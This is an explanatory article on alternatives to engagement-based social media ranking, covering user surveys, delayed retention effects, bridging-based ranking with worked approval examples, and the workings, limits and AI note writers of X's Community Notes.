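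Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change users' answers. The workshop participants said that users respond differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

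Companies can also choose the survey question that suits their goals. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions by how much each helped predict whether a user would return the next day. Without a survey answer, their model was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer to "Was this video worth your time?" left its accuracy at 78.0%, and the question about matching interests raised it to only 78.2%. Asking how likely the user was to return for similar posts raised it to 83.0%.

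Unsurprisingly, a question about returning predicts whether users return. A company that selects questions for retention would drop "worth your time", even though it is much closer to the considered judgement that reformers have in mind. A feed built on the question about returning would still follow what users say, but about something the company cares about more than they do.

People may also give the answers they think they should, for example by asking for documentaries when they actually watch prank videos. Kim and colleagues used an invented person partly to reduce this bias. The bias is a concern for questions about quality or news, but it seems less likely to explain the Twitter results, because participants who wanted to look good would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as on their own side.

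Surveys have a clear advantage against manipulation because nobody can volunteer to answer them. At Kuaishou's rate, a fake account would have to watch about 200 videos to see one questionnaire, and it could not choose which video the questionnaire covered. By contrast, people already use "report" and "block" buttons strategically against accounts they dislike, so some platforms cap the influence of these signals. Surveys offer only partial protection, however, because the model that predicts everyone else's answers relies on records of behaviour, which fake accounts can still distort.

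### Losing engagement now to keep users later

The workshop discussed several alternatives to engagement, including surveys. Most large platforms also use quality signals, which score a post the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait, spam or informative. Many participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower quality, especially on politics and health. Giving weight to quality therefore usually reduces engagement at first, but participants believed that many quality signals make people more likely to keep using a platform in the long run.

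Companies can easily miss such a benefit. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies typically decide whether to launch a change using experiments that last one or two weeks. Some teams also keep a holdout, a group of users who don't get the new features, and compare it with everyone else after 6 to 12 months. But a change that fails the first experiment isn't launched, so the later comparison doesn't include it.

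Suppose a new ranking removes clickbait. Each remaining user immediately spends 1% less time in the app, but the share of users who quit each month falls from 2% to 1.8%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Time since the change | Users left, old ranking | Users left, new ranking | Total time in the app, new against old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.9% |
| 5 months | 90.4% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
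| 12 months | 78.5% | 80.4% | +1.5% |

People click less as soon as clickbait disappears, but they give up on an app gradually. A manager who looks at the result after two weeks therefore sees a clear drop in time spent on the app and only a tiny difference in how many users leave, and will probably reject a change that would have been worthwhile after a year.

This pattern has appeared at both YouTube and Facebook. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group, for whom the ranking had not changed. Facebook did the opposite, removing several quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

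So delayed payoffs happen, but two cases aren't enough to tell how often. The cases became public through a YouTube executive, leaked documents and a journalist's book. Changes that lost engagement and never won it back would make less interesting stories, so they may be less likely to come out. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for either long-run gain. Both cases also mainly concern clickbait and similar junk, which hardly anyone defends. Nobody has shown the same reversal for a ranking that reduces political hostility.

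The evidence for survey answers is weaker still. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-run retention but that others were not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Of the tests published in 2026, Kuaishou's lasted seven days and Bakhshi and colleagues' lasted 14. The latter raised sessions per user by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, while reports of bad content fell by 1.36%. These tests suggest that a company can add survey answers without losing engagement, at least when it chooses the question and the weight with engagement in mind. They were too short to detect a benefit that takes a year to appear, as Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge.

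Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that platforms care most about long-run retention and would give up short-run engagement if they were confident that doing so would improve it. If that is right, better and longer experiments could change what platforms do without changing their motives. But such experiments would not give platforms a reason to adopt a ranking that is good for users or for politics but reduces app use even in the long run.

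### Instagram lets users choose topics

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature gives users a more direct way to state what they want. It lists the topics that Instagram thinks they are interested in, and they can remove topics or add new ones. Instagram tested the feature on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed that June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). It covers only topics so far, but Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told users that the company was working on letting them request people, "different moods or vibes" and types of content (The Verge, 2026).

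The feature depends on Instagram labelling posts correctly. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" and quickly got a video with that label, but the video showed skiing.

Instagram lets users choose what posts are about, but not the objective, which defines what makes one post better than another. A user who adds "politics" will see more politics, but has no setting for preferring the fairest political posts over those most likely to start an argument. The user can influence which posts are candidates, but Instagram still sets the weights in the value model that ranks them. Requests for moods could narrow this gap, since "calm" describes how a post treats its subject. Someone who wants a different objective altogether needs a different ranking, such as the feeds that outsiders can build on Bluesky, a smaller network.

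Researchers have built prototypes that get closer to this. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants' answers to a survey about their values set the weights used to reorder posts from their own X feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) instead interviews people about what they want from a feed and builds one from the conversation. Participants preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When people set their preferences through a structured form, they showed no clear preference, choosing the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%.

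An interview takes much more effort from users than a menu of settings, and most users don't use even the menu. On most of the platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users touched any ranking control other than following accounts. Prompts and more visible buttons can increase use, by as much as a factor of ten on one platform, but the default setting matters far more. When Meta let people choose to hide the like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

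## Bridging-based ranking: rewarding approval from people who usually disagree

Instagram's topic settings change what one user sees but do little to change what people post. A politician who gains from insulting opponents will keep doing so as long as most users stay on the default ranking. Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher, raised this problem in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), a proposal he wrote at Harvard's Belfer Center. He treats ranking as a system of rewards, because people can turn attention into money and power. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts the most, and letting users pick their own ranking leaves journalists and politicians with much the same incentives. Ovadya wanted to change the default instead, so that people would gain reach by writing things that help opposed groups understand each other.

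### A goal that leaves room for disagreement

Bridging aims to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively, deliberate or cooperate. Ovadya gives the example of a feed that could show either of two articles about immigration, one likely to widen the division between the two sides and one likely to help them understand each other. Readers of the second article may understand the other side better and still want the same border policy.

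Ovadya developed the idea further with Luke Thorburn, a doctoral researcher at King's College London. Their 2023 Nieman Lab article for a general audience, *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides*, borrows the idea of "conflict transformation" from mediators, who try to make a conflict more constructive without necessarily ending it. Bridging therefore doesn't mean promoting the political centre, since a centrist can infuriate both sides. A socialist's post about a factory closure could rank well if it is written in a way that conservatives respect.

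The definition is also causal, in that a feed is bridging only to the extent that its choice of posts increases understanding and trust. The same system could bridge with one set of weights and polarise with another. This standard is demanding because no platform can observe trust when it ranks a post, so engineers have to use proxies.

### Mapping who disagrees with whom

To find posts that cross a divide, a platform first needs some idea of where the divide is. It can get this from what Ovadya and Thorburn call a relation model, which represents how people relate to each other and to the items they react to. One kind is a network, such as who follows whom on X, where two clusters with few links between them suggest a divide. Another kind places each user in a space, near people who react to posts in similar ways.

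Large platforms' recommendation systems typically already summarise each user's past behaviour as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This list works as a position in such a space, so platforms don't have to ask users how they vote. But the clearest divide in the data could be between sports fans and everyone else rather than between political groups.

The platform then needs a signal for each post, which it can add to the value model at any weight. A weight of zero leaves the old engagement-ranked feed unchanged. Finally, the platform needs metrics to judge whether the system works, which might include the average thermometer gap among users.

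A platform should not measure the success of bridging-based ranking just by counting the signal it ranks on, a mistake Facebook made with its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) points. If it counted posts with cross-party approval, it could double the count by showing more pictures of puppies, without changing what anyone thinks of the other party.

### Signals from reactions, surveys and content

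The most widely used signal is diverse approval, which means positive reactions to one item from people who normally disagree with each other. The theory is that if someone you usually disagree with likes a post, the post was probably written in good faith, and you may give it a second look. An early version ran on YourView, an Australian discussion site that operated before the 2013 federal election. YourView gave each participant a credibility score, which rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. Support from credible opponents counted for more.

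Ranking by reaction patterns is practical because the software doesn't need to understand the post. Facebook's attempt to treat civic posts differently ran into trouble in countries where its software failed to recognise those posts. A signal based on who liked what can work in any language and on video, although a like may not mean the same thing everywhere.

A platform could also survey some users with a feeling thermometer after they have scrolled for a while, link their answers to the posts they had just seen, and train a model to predict which posts go with warmer feelings. This is closer to the real goal than counting likes. But a user may see dozens of posts before answering, and any one of them probably changes the answer very little, so the platform would need an enormous number of answers to distinguish the posts' effects.

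The remaining option is to analyse the content. Before anyone has reacted to a post, a classifier can estimate whether it dehumanises people, blames a whole group or gives reasons. But somebody has to decide what respectful writing looks like, and the software may apply that standard unevenly. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which civility classifiers disproportionately flagged comments in African American English and comments about encounters with racism.

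Exposure to posts from the other side is a poor ranking signal, though it is easy to compute and doesn't depend on users' reactions. Increasing that exposure is many people's first idea for reducing polarization, but Ovadya cites a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. Tone may be part of the reason, because many of the posts that reach people from the other side are hostile. A feed that rewards exposure would fully reward a Republican's insult for reaching a Democrat, while one that rewards diverse approval would give it very little, since few Democrats would like it.

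### An example with two equal groups

Suppose a platform's users form two equal groups, Blue and Red, and the platform measures what share of each group approves of three posts. Post P is an attack on Red politicians, post Q is a careful article about immigration, and the third post is a cat video.

| | Blue approval | Red approval | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post P | 95% | 15% | 55% | 0.143 |
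| Post Q | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 0.275 |
| Cat video | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.490 |

Ranking by average approval puts P above Q, because near-unanimous support from Blue makes up for Red's dislike. Ranking by the product of the two groups' approval rates puts Q well above P. The product is the chance that a randomly chosen Blue user and a randomly chosen Red user both approve.

The difference is larger when the groups are unequal. If Blue makes up 80% of users, P's overall approval rises to 79%, compared with 54% for Q, and P ranks above the cat video. The products stay the same because they don't depend on group size.

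Multiplying approval rates can still favor lopsided posts. P would overtake Q if Red approval of P rose from 15% to 29%, even though most of Red would still dislike P. A stricter rule could rank each post by the lower of its two approval rates. P would then need more than 50% approval from Red to overtake Q.

The cat video wins under all of these rules because both groups like it, but it doesn't help them understand each other's views on immigration. A feed ranked only by diverse approval might fill up with pets and recipes and push both careful political writing and insults down.

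In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple version of bridging could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but could also push down links about controversial topics. They suggest that bridging may have to take topics into account.

One way to do that would be to compare each post with others on the same subject. Suppose the average product is 0.15 for immigration posts and 0.45 for animal videos (both figures are invented). Q is then 0.125 above the average for its subject and the cat video is 0.04 above, so Q would rank first. The platform would still have to decide how much of the feed each topic should get, which it can't determine from approval rates.

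### Facebook's comments and Polis

Facebook tested diverse approval on comments before the idea was called bridging-based ranking. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen describe tests of what staff called "diverse positive motifs". According to Nieman Lab, comments that drew positive reactions from a varied audience tended to be better, and users were "much less likely" to report them as bullying, hateful or an incitement to violence.

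This is encouraging, but it comes from a summary by two advocates of bridging that gives no numbers. The drop in reports is also partly a result of how the ranking selects comments, since people are unlikely to report a comment they like, and comments that both sides like will therefore attract fewer reports. To learn whether the ranking improved conversations, one would want to know whether people wrote better comments after seeing the reordered ones.

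It is also unclear what became of the test. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* describes ranking comments by factors such as their general relevance and popularity, and the user's recent activity.

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, relies on bridging more fully. Participants write short statements about a question and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, which they see one at a time. Polis records these votes as +1, −1 and 0 in a table with a row for each participant. It then compresses the table into a flat map where each participant is a point and people who voted alike are close together, and divides the participants into two to five groups.

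Polis gives the most prominence to statements with high agreement in every group. Participants can then write variations that might win even broader support, so the ranking gives them a reason to look for common ground. Polis also chooses which statement to show next partly by how much a vote on it will reveal about the groups, whereas a social media feed would choose the one most likely to keep the person on the site.

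Taiwan has used Polis in consultations on digital policy, and the United Nations used a similar tool, Remesh, to look for shared views in Libya during its civil war. These cases show that the method can be used in real political disagreements. They are weaker evidence that it works better than simply ranking statements by popularity, since Ovadya doesn't compare them with consultations that did that.

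A consultation is also an easier setting for bridging than a feed. Everyone is discussing the same question, so comments don't compete with unrelated posts. Participants vote explicitly, and they have come to take part in a discussion, while someone scrolling through Facebook may just want to be entertained.

### A controlled comparison of five rankings

The best-known laboratory experiment directly comparing bridging with other rankings is reported in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024; published again at a computing conference in 2026). About 500 Americans first upvoted, downvoted or passed on 72 short posts arguing for or against six claims. Three claims were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts with a right answer, such as whether July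 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

About 1,000 new participants then gave their own belief about each claim on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts about it, and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five rules for choosing the posts:

| Rule | Posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Most upvotes and downvotes combined |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the participant's own political side |
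| Bridging | Most even ratio of conservative to liberal upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the participant's own side |

The intelligence-based rule is meant to show people good arguments that their own side overlooks, so that the group as a whole makes better judgements.

To compare the rules, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each condition. They measured how much the spread of beliefs in a group had narrowed on matters of opinion, and how much closer the group's average had moved to the truth on forecasts. They calculated how often a group from one condition did better than a group from another, with 50% meaning no difference.

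| Compared with | Bridging did better on consensus | Intelligence-based did better on group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Bridging | – | 57% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – |

Bridging produced more consensus than the personalised engagement feed, which most resembles a real platform's, but less than the other three feeds, including the one with posts picked at random. The intelligence-based rule did better on accuracy than three of its rivals but far worse than plain engagement, even though participants found the plain engagement feed the least civil and most emotional of the five.

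The publicity made the alternatives look better than the results did. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence-based algorithm improved accuracy compared with both random and engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 figures, this holds only for the personalised version of engagement-based ranking. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* is more careful, describing the support for both alternatives as partial and the effects as highly topic-specific.

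I would not count the result heavily against bridging either.

The experiment's bridging rule used only the ratio of the two sides' upvotes, so a post that 2% of each side liked would rank above post Q, whose approval rates are 55% and 50%. Multiplying the rates would put the 2% post at the bottom. The experiment also measured the spread of opinions about religion, but bridging is supposed to increase trust, and a narrower spread is weak evidence of that. The accuracy results rest on only three forecasts, so a rule could do well because its posts happened to support the right answer.

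In the first stage of the experiment, participants were told to upvote posts they agreed with or thought more people should see. They upvoted 57% of the posts that fitted their existing belief and 24% of those that didn't, so approval largely measures agreement. A ranking built on diverse approval will therefore tend to favour posts that both sides already agree with over posts that help them understand a disagreement.

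A bridging feed can also give people a false picture of what others are saying. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network. Engagement-based ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants overestimated how normal such posts were, and this was linked to a greater intention to write them. A bridging algorithm showed fewer of these posts but led participants to underestimate how common some of them were.

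### What a platform would gain or lose

Ovadya gives several reasons a company might adopt bridging anyway. Bridging could improve the company's reputation with advertisers and regulators, and users might stay longer if the experience became more pleasant. It could also reduce moderation costs, because people would write fewer attacks if attacks no longer earned attention. He notes that Meta was paying a single moderation contractor more than $500 million a year.

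At Meta's 2026 revenue, a 1% drop in ads seen would cost the company about $2.5 billion a year, five times the whole contract, so moderation savings alone would cover only a very small loss of engagement. In Burton's experiment, participants gave the personalised engagement feed the most upvotes and rated it the most insightful, which suggests that users may not welcome the switch at first.

### Whose divides, and which bridges

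A relation model has to leave out most divides. A model of American politics may sort people into left and right and ignore differences of religion, class or region. In a basketball example from Revel and colleagues, the two groups are fans of the Boston Celtics and the New York Knicks, and bridging may over-promote posts about Kadeem Allen because he played for both teams.

Ovadya replies that no ranking is neutral, so somebody is already making choices like these. He would give the decision to citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the people affected hears from experts and interested parties, then recommends a policy. He accepts that an assembly might reject bridging altogether. This is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but a platform with users in a hundred countries would need many assemblies, and nothing obliges the platform to follow their advice.

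Bridging-based ranking can reward bad posts even when the divide is well chosen. If 60% of Blue and 60% of Red enjoy a post mocking a small minority, the product of its approval rates is 0.36, which is higher than post Q's. The minority's objections barely affect the score when its members make up a few percent of each group. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the problem and suggest further limits on what kinds of bridging to reward. Those limits would require someone to judge what posts say, which ranking by diverse approval was meant to avoid.

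### Minority views and protest

Revel and colleagues measured how often diverse approval leaves people out. They used comments from Remesh sessions in the summer of 2024, in which about 300 Americans answered ten questions about campus protests and voted on each other's answers. For each question, they picked the top eight comments under each of three rankings and counted the participants who approved of none of the eight.

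| Ranking | Left out | Left out with the representation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% |
| Approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% |
| Content classifiers for qualities such as nuance and respect | 4% | 2% |

Diverse approval left out 15%, which supports the objection, but ranking by popularity did slightly worse. The content classifiers did best, although they didn't use data on who approved of what.

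The representation rule comes from the theory of elections. With 300 people and eight places, a fair share is one place for every 37.5 people, so if any 38 people all approve of the same comment, at least one of them must approve of something in the top eight. This is a weak guarantee, since the other 37 could still be left out. In practice, though, under the first two rankings the rule cut by more than two-thirds the number of people who had no comment they liked in the top eight. It only slightly lowered the scores that each ranking was designed to maximise. The researchers reordered old comments and inferred some of the votes, so they recommend testing the rule on live users.

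A rule like this protects groups that are large enough to claim a place. It does less for new causes with few supporters, which critics of bridging especially worry about. Social movements often begin by making people angry. A campaign for women's suffrage would have scored badly in any country where most men opposed it, even if the campaigners wrote politely.

Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging might stifle activism, and says researchers need to learn to tell constructive from destructive conflict. That is hard to do from likes, because a protest that exposes an injustice and a smear that invents one can both get 95% approval on one side and 15% on the other. The concern about activism seems strongest for a feed that ranks by diverse approval alone. It seems weaker for a feed that gives diverse approval a modest weight alongside other signals, because an unpopular cause can still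 reach people who want to hear about it.

### Bait and borrowed identities

If ranking rewarded bridging, some people would write posts that only appear to bridge. A mild example is "Can we all agree that nurses deserve more respect?", which almost everyone would approve of but learn nothing from. Comparing posts only with others on the same topic would help against cat videos, but less against posts like this one, which can pass as health policy.

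Fake accounts are a more serious threat. Suppose 200 Red users have voted on post P and 30 approve, which gives the 15% in the example. An operator who adds 40 approving accounts that the relation model places in Red raises the rate to 29%, enough to put P above Q. The operator could also use Red accounts to vote against Q, since a low approval rate in either group lowers the product.

The operator's accounts would first have to like what Red users like until the model classifies them as Red. That takes more work than buying likes from accounts with no history, but the operator can reuse the accounts. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open whether bridging is easier or harder to manipulate than the rankings platforms use now. X's Community Notes is the best place to find out, because approval from people who usually disagree determines which of its fact-checking notes the public sees.

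## Community Notes: a bridging algorithm in daily use

Community Notes lets users of X add short corrections or context to other people's posts. The public sees a note only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. The programme began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. In late 2022 Twitter renamed it and started showing approved notes under posts, and over the next two years it let in users from the rest of the world. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, updated with data to June 2026), 1.4 million people have written or rated at least one note. X has relied on diverse approval every day for years, though to select notes rather than to rank posts.

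### How a note reaches the public

Suppose a post claims that a photo shows yesterday's flood. A contributor writes a short note saying the photo is from 2017, with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and tick their reasons. X shows the note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. X's staff don't vote on individual notes.

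Every note starts as "Needs More Ratings". It can then become "Helpful", which puts it under the post for everyone, or "Not Helpful". *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the X team that runs the programme, reports that in practice a note needs about 10 ratings to become Helpful and about five to become Not Helpful. X recalculates the status as ratings come in, so a note can lose it. The company publishes the code and, after a 48-hour delay, the ratings, so outsiders know much more about Community Notes than about most ranking systems.

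### The formula

The ratings form a huge table with a row for each contributor and a column for each note. Most of it is empty because nobody rates more than a tiny share of the notes. X analyses the table with matrix factorization, a method that infers hidden positions of users and items from a sparse table of ratings. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the model:

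predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note intercept + (rater position × note position)

Leniency is how readily a person rates notes as helpful in general. The rater's and the note's positions are each a single number representing viewpoint, which the software estimates from which people tend to rate alike. In practice, negative positions correspond to left-leaning ratings and positive ones to right-leaning ratings. When a rater's and a note's positions have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating.

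The note intercept is the part of a note's support that the raters' viewpoints do not explain. X shows the note if its intercept is above about 0.40.

The software estimates all of these values at once, looking for the set that makes the following total as small as possible:

squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (squared mean, leniencies and note intercepts) + 0.03 × (squared positions)

The last two terms penalize large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives their weights as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for positions, so a large intercept is penalized five times as heavily as an equally large position. If viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the software will therefore mostly use that explanation.

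Three invented notes show the effect. The overall mean is 0.2, every rater has zero leniency, and each rater's position is either −0.5 (left) or +0.5 (right).

| | Left raters' average | Right raters' average | Note position | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split note | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| Shared note | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| One-sided note | no ratings | 1 | 0.89 | 0.36 | No |

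For the split note, the model has to satisfy two equations:

- right: 0.2 + intercept + 0.5 × position = 1
- left: 0.2 + intercept − 0.5 × position = 0

Adding them gives 0.4 + 2 × intercept = 1, so the intercept is 0.3. The number of raters on each side doesn't affect the intercept. If 900 people on the right rated the note helpful and 100 on the left rated it unhelpful, its average rating would be 0.9, the same as the shared note's, but its intercept would still be 0.3.

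The one-sided note gives only one equation, intercept + 0.5 × position = 0.8, which many pairs of values satisfy. The software picks the pair with the lowest total penalty. An intercept of 0.8 with a position of zero has a penalty of 5 × 0.8² = 3.2, while an intercept of 0.36 with a position of 0.89 has a penalty of only about 1.4, the lowest possible. If the intercept and position had been penalized equally, the intercept would have been 0.64 and the note would have appeared, although nobody on the left had rated it.

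These figures assume that the model fits the ratings exactly, but it comes close to this only when a note has many ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the penalty on a note's intercept stays the same however many people rate the note, while the influence of the ratings grows with each one added. A good note with few ratings therefore gets a score closer to zero than an exact fit would give it.

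A note can also pass without majority support on both sides. In the example, the split note would pass if left-leaning raters gave it an average of just over 0.2, which they would if slightly more than one in five called it helpful and the rest did not. But according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, X uses a separate filter in addition to the intercept to hold back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines.

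### Most notes never appear

In data up to January 2025, Selvam and colleagues found that 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had Helpful status, 4.0% were Not Helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The Helpful share was slightly higher, at 9.4%, among notes written between January 2024 and June 2026, but Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the share had been broadly falling since May 2024.

The share seems to be low both because hardly anyone looks at most notes and because the two sides rarely agree. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings, so they had practically no chance of appearing whatever people thought of them. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement.

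After accounting for viewpoint, the Community Notes formula gives all raters equal influence on a note's score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that this is partly why the system is slow.

Requiring agreement before a note is shown tends to leave out the claims that people are fighting over, and politics is especially difficult. In R Street Institute's data from September 2025 to March 2026, 8.9% of all human-written notes became Helpful, but only 5.7% of those about politics did. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports on a study that found X's notes missed the vast majority of false election claims during the November 2026 midterm campaign, including some that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted.

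The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on health. In a check cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, medical professionals found 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. Health claims may be an easy case, though, because notes can usually link to authoritative sources.

### How much a note slows a false post

Two analyses cited by Miller and colleagues found that notes reduce the spread of the posts they appear under. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

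But a note can't undo the effects a post had before the note appeared. R Street Institute puts the median time from writing a note to its first verdict at about six hours, and one verdict in ten takes nearly two days. These figures exclude the time before anyone writes a note and the notes that never get a verdict.

Suppose, using invented repost counts, that a false post would collect 1,000 reposts without a note, 700 of them before the note appears. If the note cuts the remaining 300 by 46%, it prevents 138 reposts, or about 14% of the total. If contributors had rated the note sooner and it had appeared after the first 100 reposts, it would have prevented 414, three times as many.

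### Notes that disappear again

Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their Helpful status and disappeared from the post. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were about health or politics, or if the post came from an influential account or a left-leaning author.

Displaying a note seems to be part of the reason it later disappears. The number of ratings jumped as soon as a note became public. Contributors with views close to the note writer's added support, while those with opposing views added more negative ratings. The researchers estimated what would have happened without this reaction and found that the opponents' ratings accounted for a substantial part of the disappearances.

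A modest shift in ratings can remove a displayed note. In the example above, a note that averages 0.65 on both sides has an intercept of 0.45. If opponents arrive after the note appears and their side's average falls to 0.5, the intercept drops to 0.375. X removes a displayed note when its intercept falls below 0.39, so it would remove this one.

Some of these notes probably deserved to disappear, because a wider group of raters may spot errors that the first ten missed. Chuai and colleagues measured whether notes kept their status, not whether they were accurate. But if late raters were mainly catching mistakes, people on the writer's side would probably have turned against the notes too, and they mostly did the opposite. X's current system includes a period for gathering more ratings on provisionally helpful notes, which should reduce such reversals but add some delay.

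### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Three other large platforms have introduced similar systems. TikTok calls its version Footnotes, and YouTube has tested notes on videos. Meta made the biggest change, announcing in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Meta (2025) describes the system in a request for advice to its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its content decisions. Meta started with X's published algorithm and now calculates a "Helpful Consensus" score. One part of the score counts helpful ratings from contributors with enough rating history. The other measures whether those ratings come from people who have disagreed before, including on similar topics. Meta doesn't publish an exact threshold. Notes can be up to 500 characters long and must include a link, and contributors can't add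 them to advertisements.

Meta doesn't reduce a post's reach or penalize its author when the post gets a note. The company therefore doesn't have to give up engagement by changing its ranking, which may help explain why notes have spread faster than bridging-based feeds.

The saving on fact-checkers is less straightforward, because notes often cite their work. R Street Institute lists Reuters, Snopes and AFP Fact Check among the sources that AI-written notes used most. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks and fewer get written, contributors will have less to link to.

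When it made its request, Meta ran notes only in the United States. It asked the board which factors to consider, and how to weigh them, when deciding which countries to leave out of an expansion. One of its concerns was that the algorithm needs a history of disagreement. In some countries people may disagree less, or along ethnic rather than political lines. X's algorithm gives each rater a single position, so it can capture only one such divide at a time.

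Little is known about how well Meta's version works. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed its notes from the 2026 midterms, the first nationwide American vote since the change. Contributors challenged politicians but behaved differently from professional fact-checkers.

### Volunteers who don't stay

The system depends on unpaid work. Since late 2024, about 40,000 people a month have written at least one note, and about 605,000 a month write or rate notes. The top 1% of note writers have produced 36% of all Helpful notes, the ones the public sees, since 2024.

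New authors are leaving faster than they used to. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. X could replace them while it was opening the programme to new countries, but now everyone is eligible.

An obvious explanation is that people get tired of writing notes that nobody sees. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing authors whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Near the threshold, chance largely determines which side a note falls on, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Having the first note published raised the probability of writing a second by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%. The margin of error runs from −3.3 to +23.5 points, so the true effect could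 be large or zero.

In May 2025, a fault briefly stopped X from showing any notes, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Those who carried on may not have noticed the fault.

### AI takes over much of the writing

In September 2025 X began to admit AI programs as note writers. They can propose notes but not rate them, and X labels their notes as AI-written. Their share of the notes that the public sees grew quickly:

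| Period | Share of publicly shown notes |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 5–10% a day, from eight AI accounts |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 13.9%, from all AI accounts |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight AI accounts |
| June 2026 | 52%, from X's own AI writer alone |

The figures come, in order, from Columbia Journalism Review, R Street Institute, Indicator (a publication about online deception) and Miller and colleagues.

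X set up Community Notes so that users, not the company, would correct posts, but X's own software now writes just over half of the notes that the public sees. Users still decide which drafts appear. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme, and Miller and colleagues confirm that the company's "Community Writer" uses several accounts. Indicator's description in May of the people behind the bots as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers" turned out to be largely wrong.

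The Community Writer starts with posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or posting questions such as "@grok is this true?". One model picks the posts most likely to get a Helpful note. Two versions of Grok, X's in-house language model, then research each post and each write up to three drafts, and further models discard drafts that contributors would probably reject. After submitting a note, the software checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. These deletions save contributors some work. The Community Writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June but used only 22% of all ratings.

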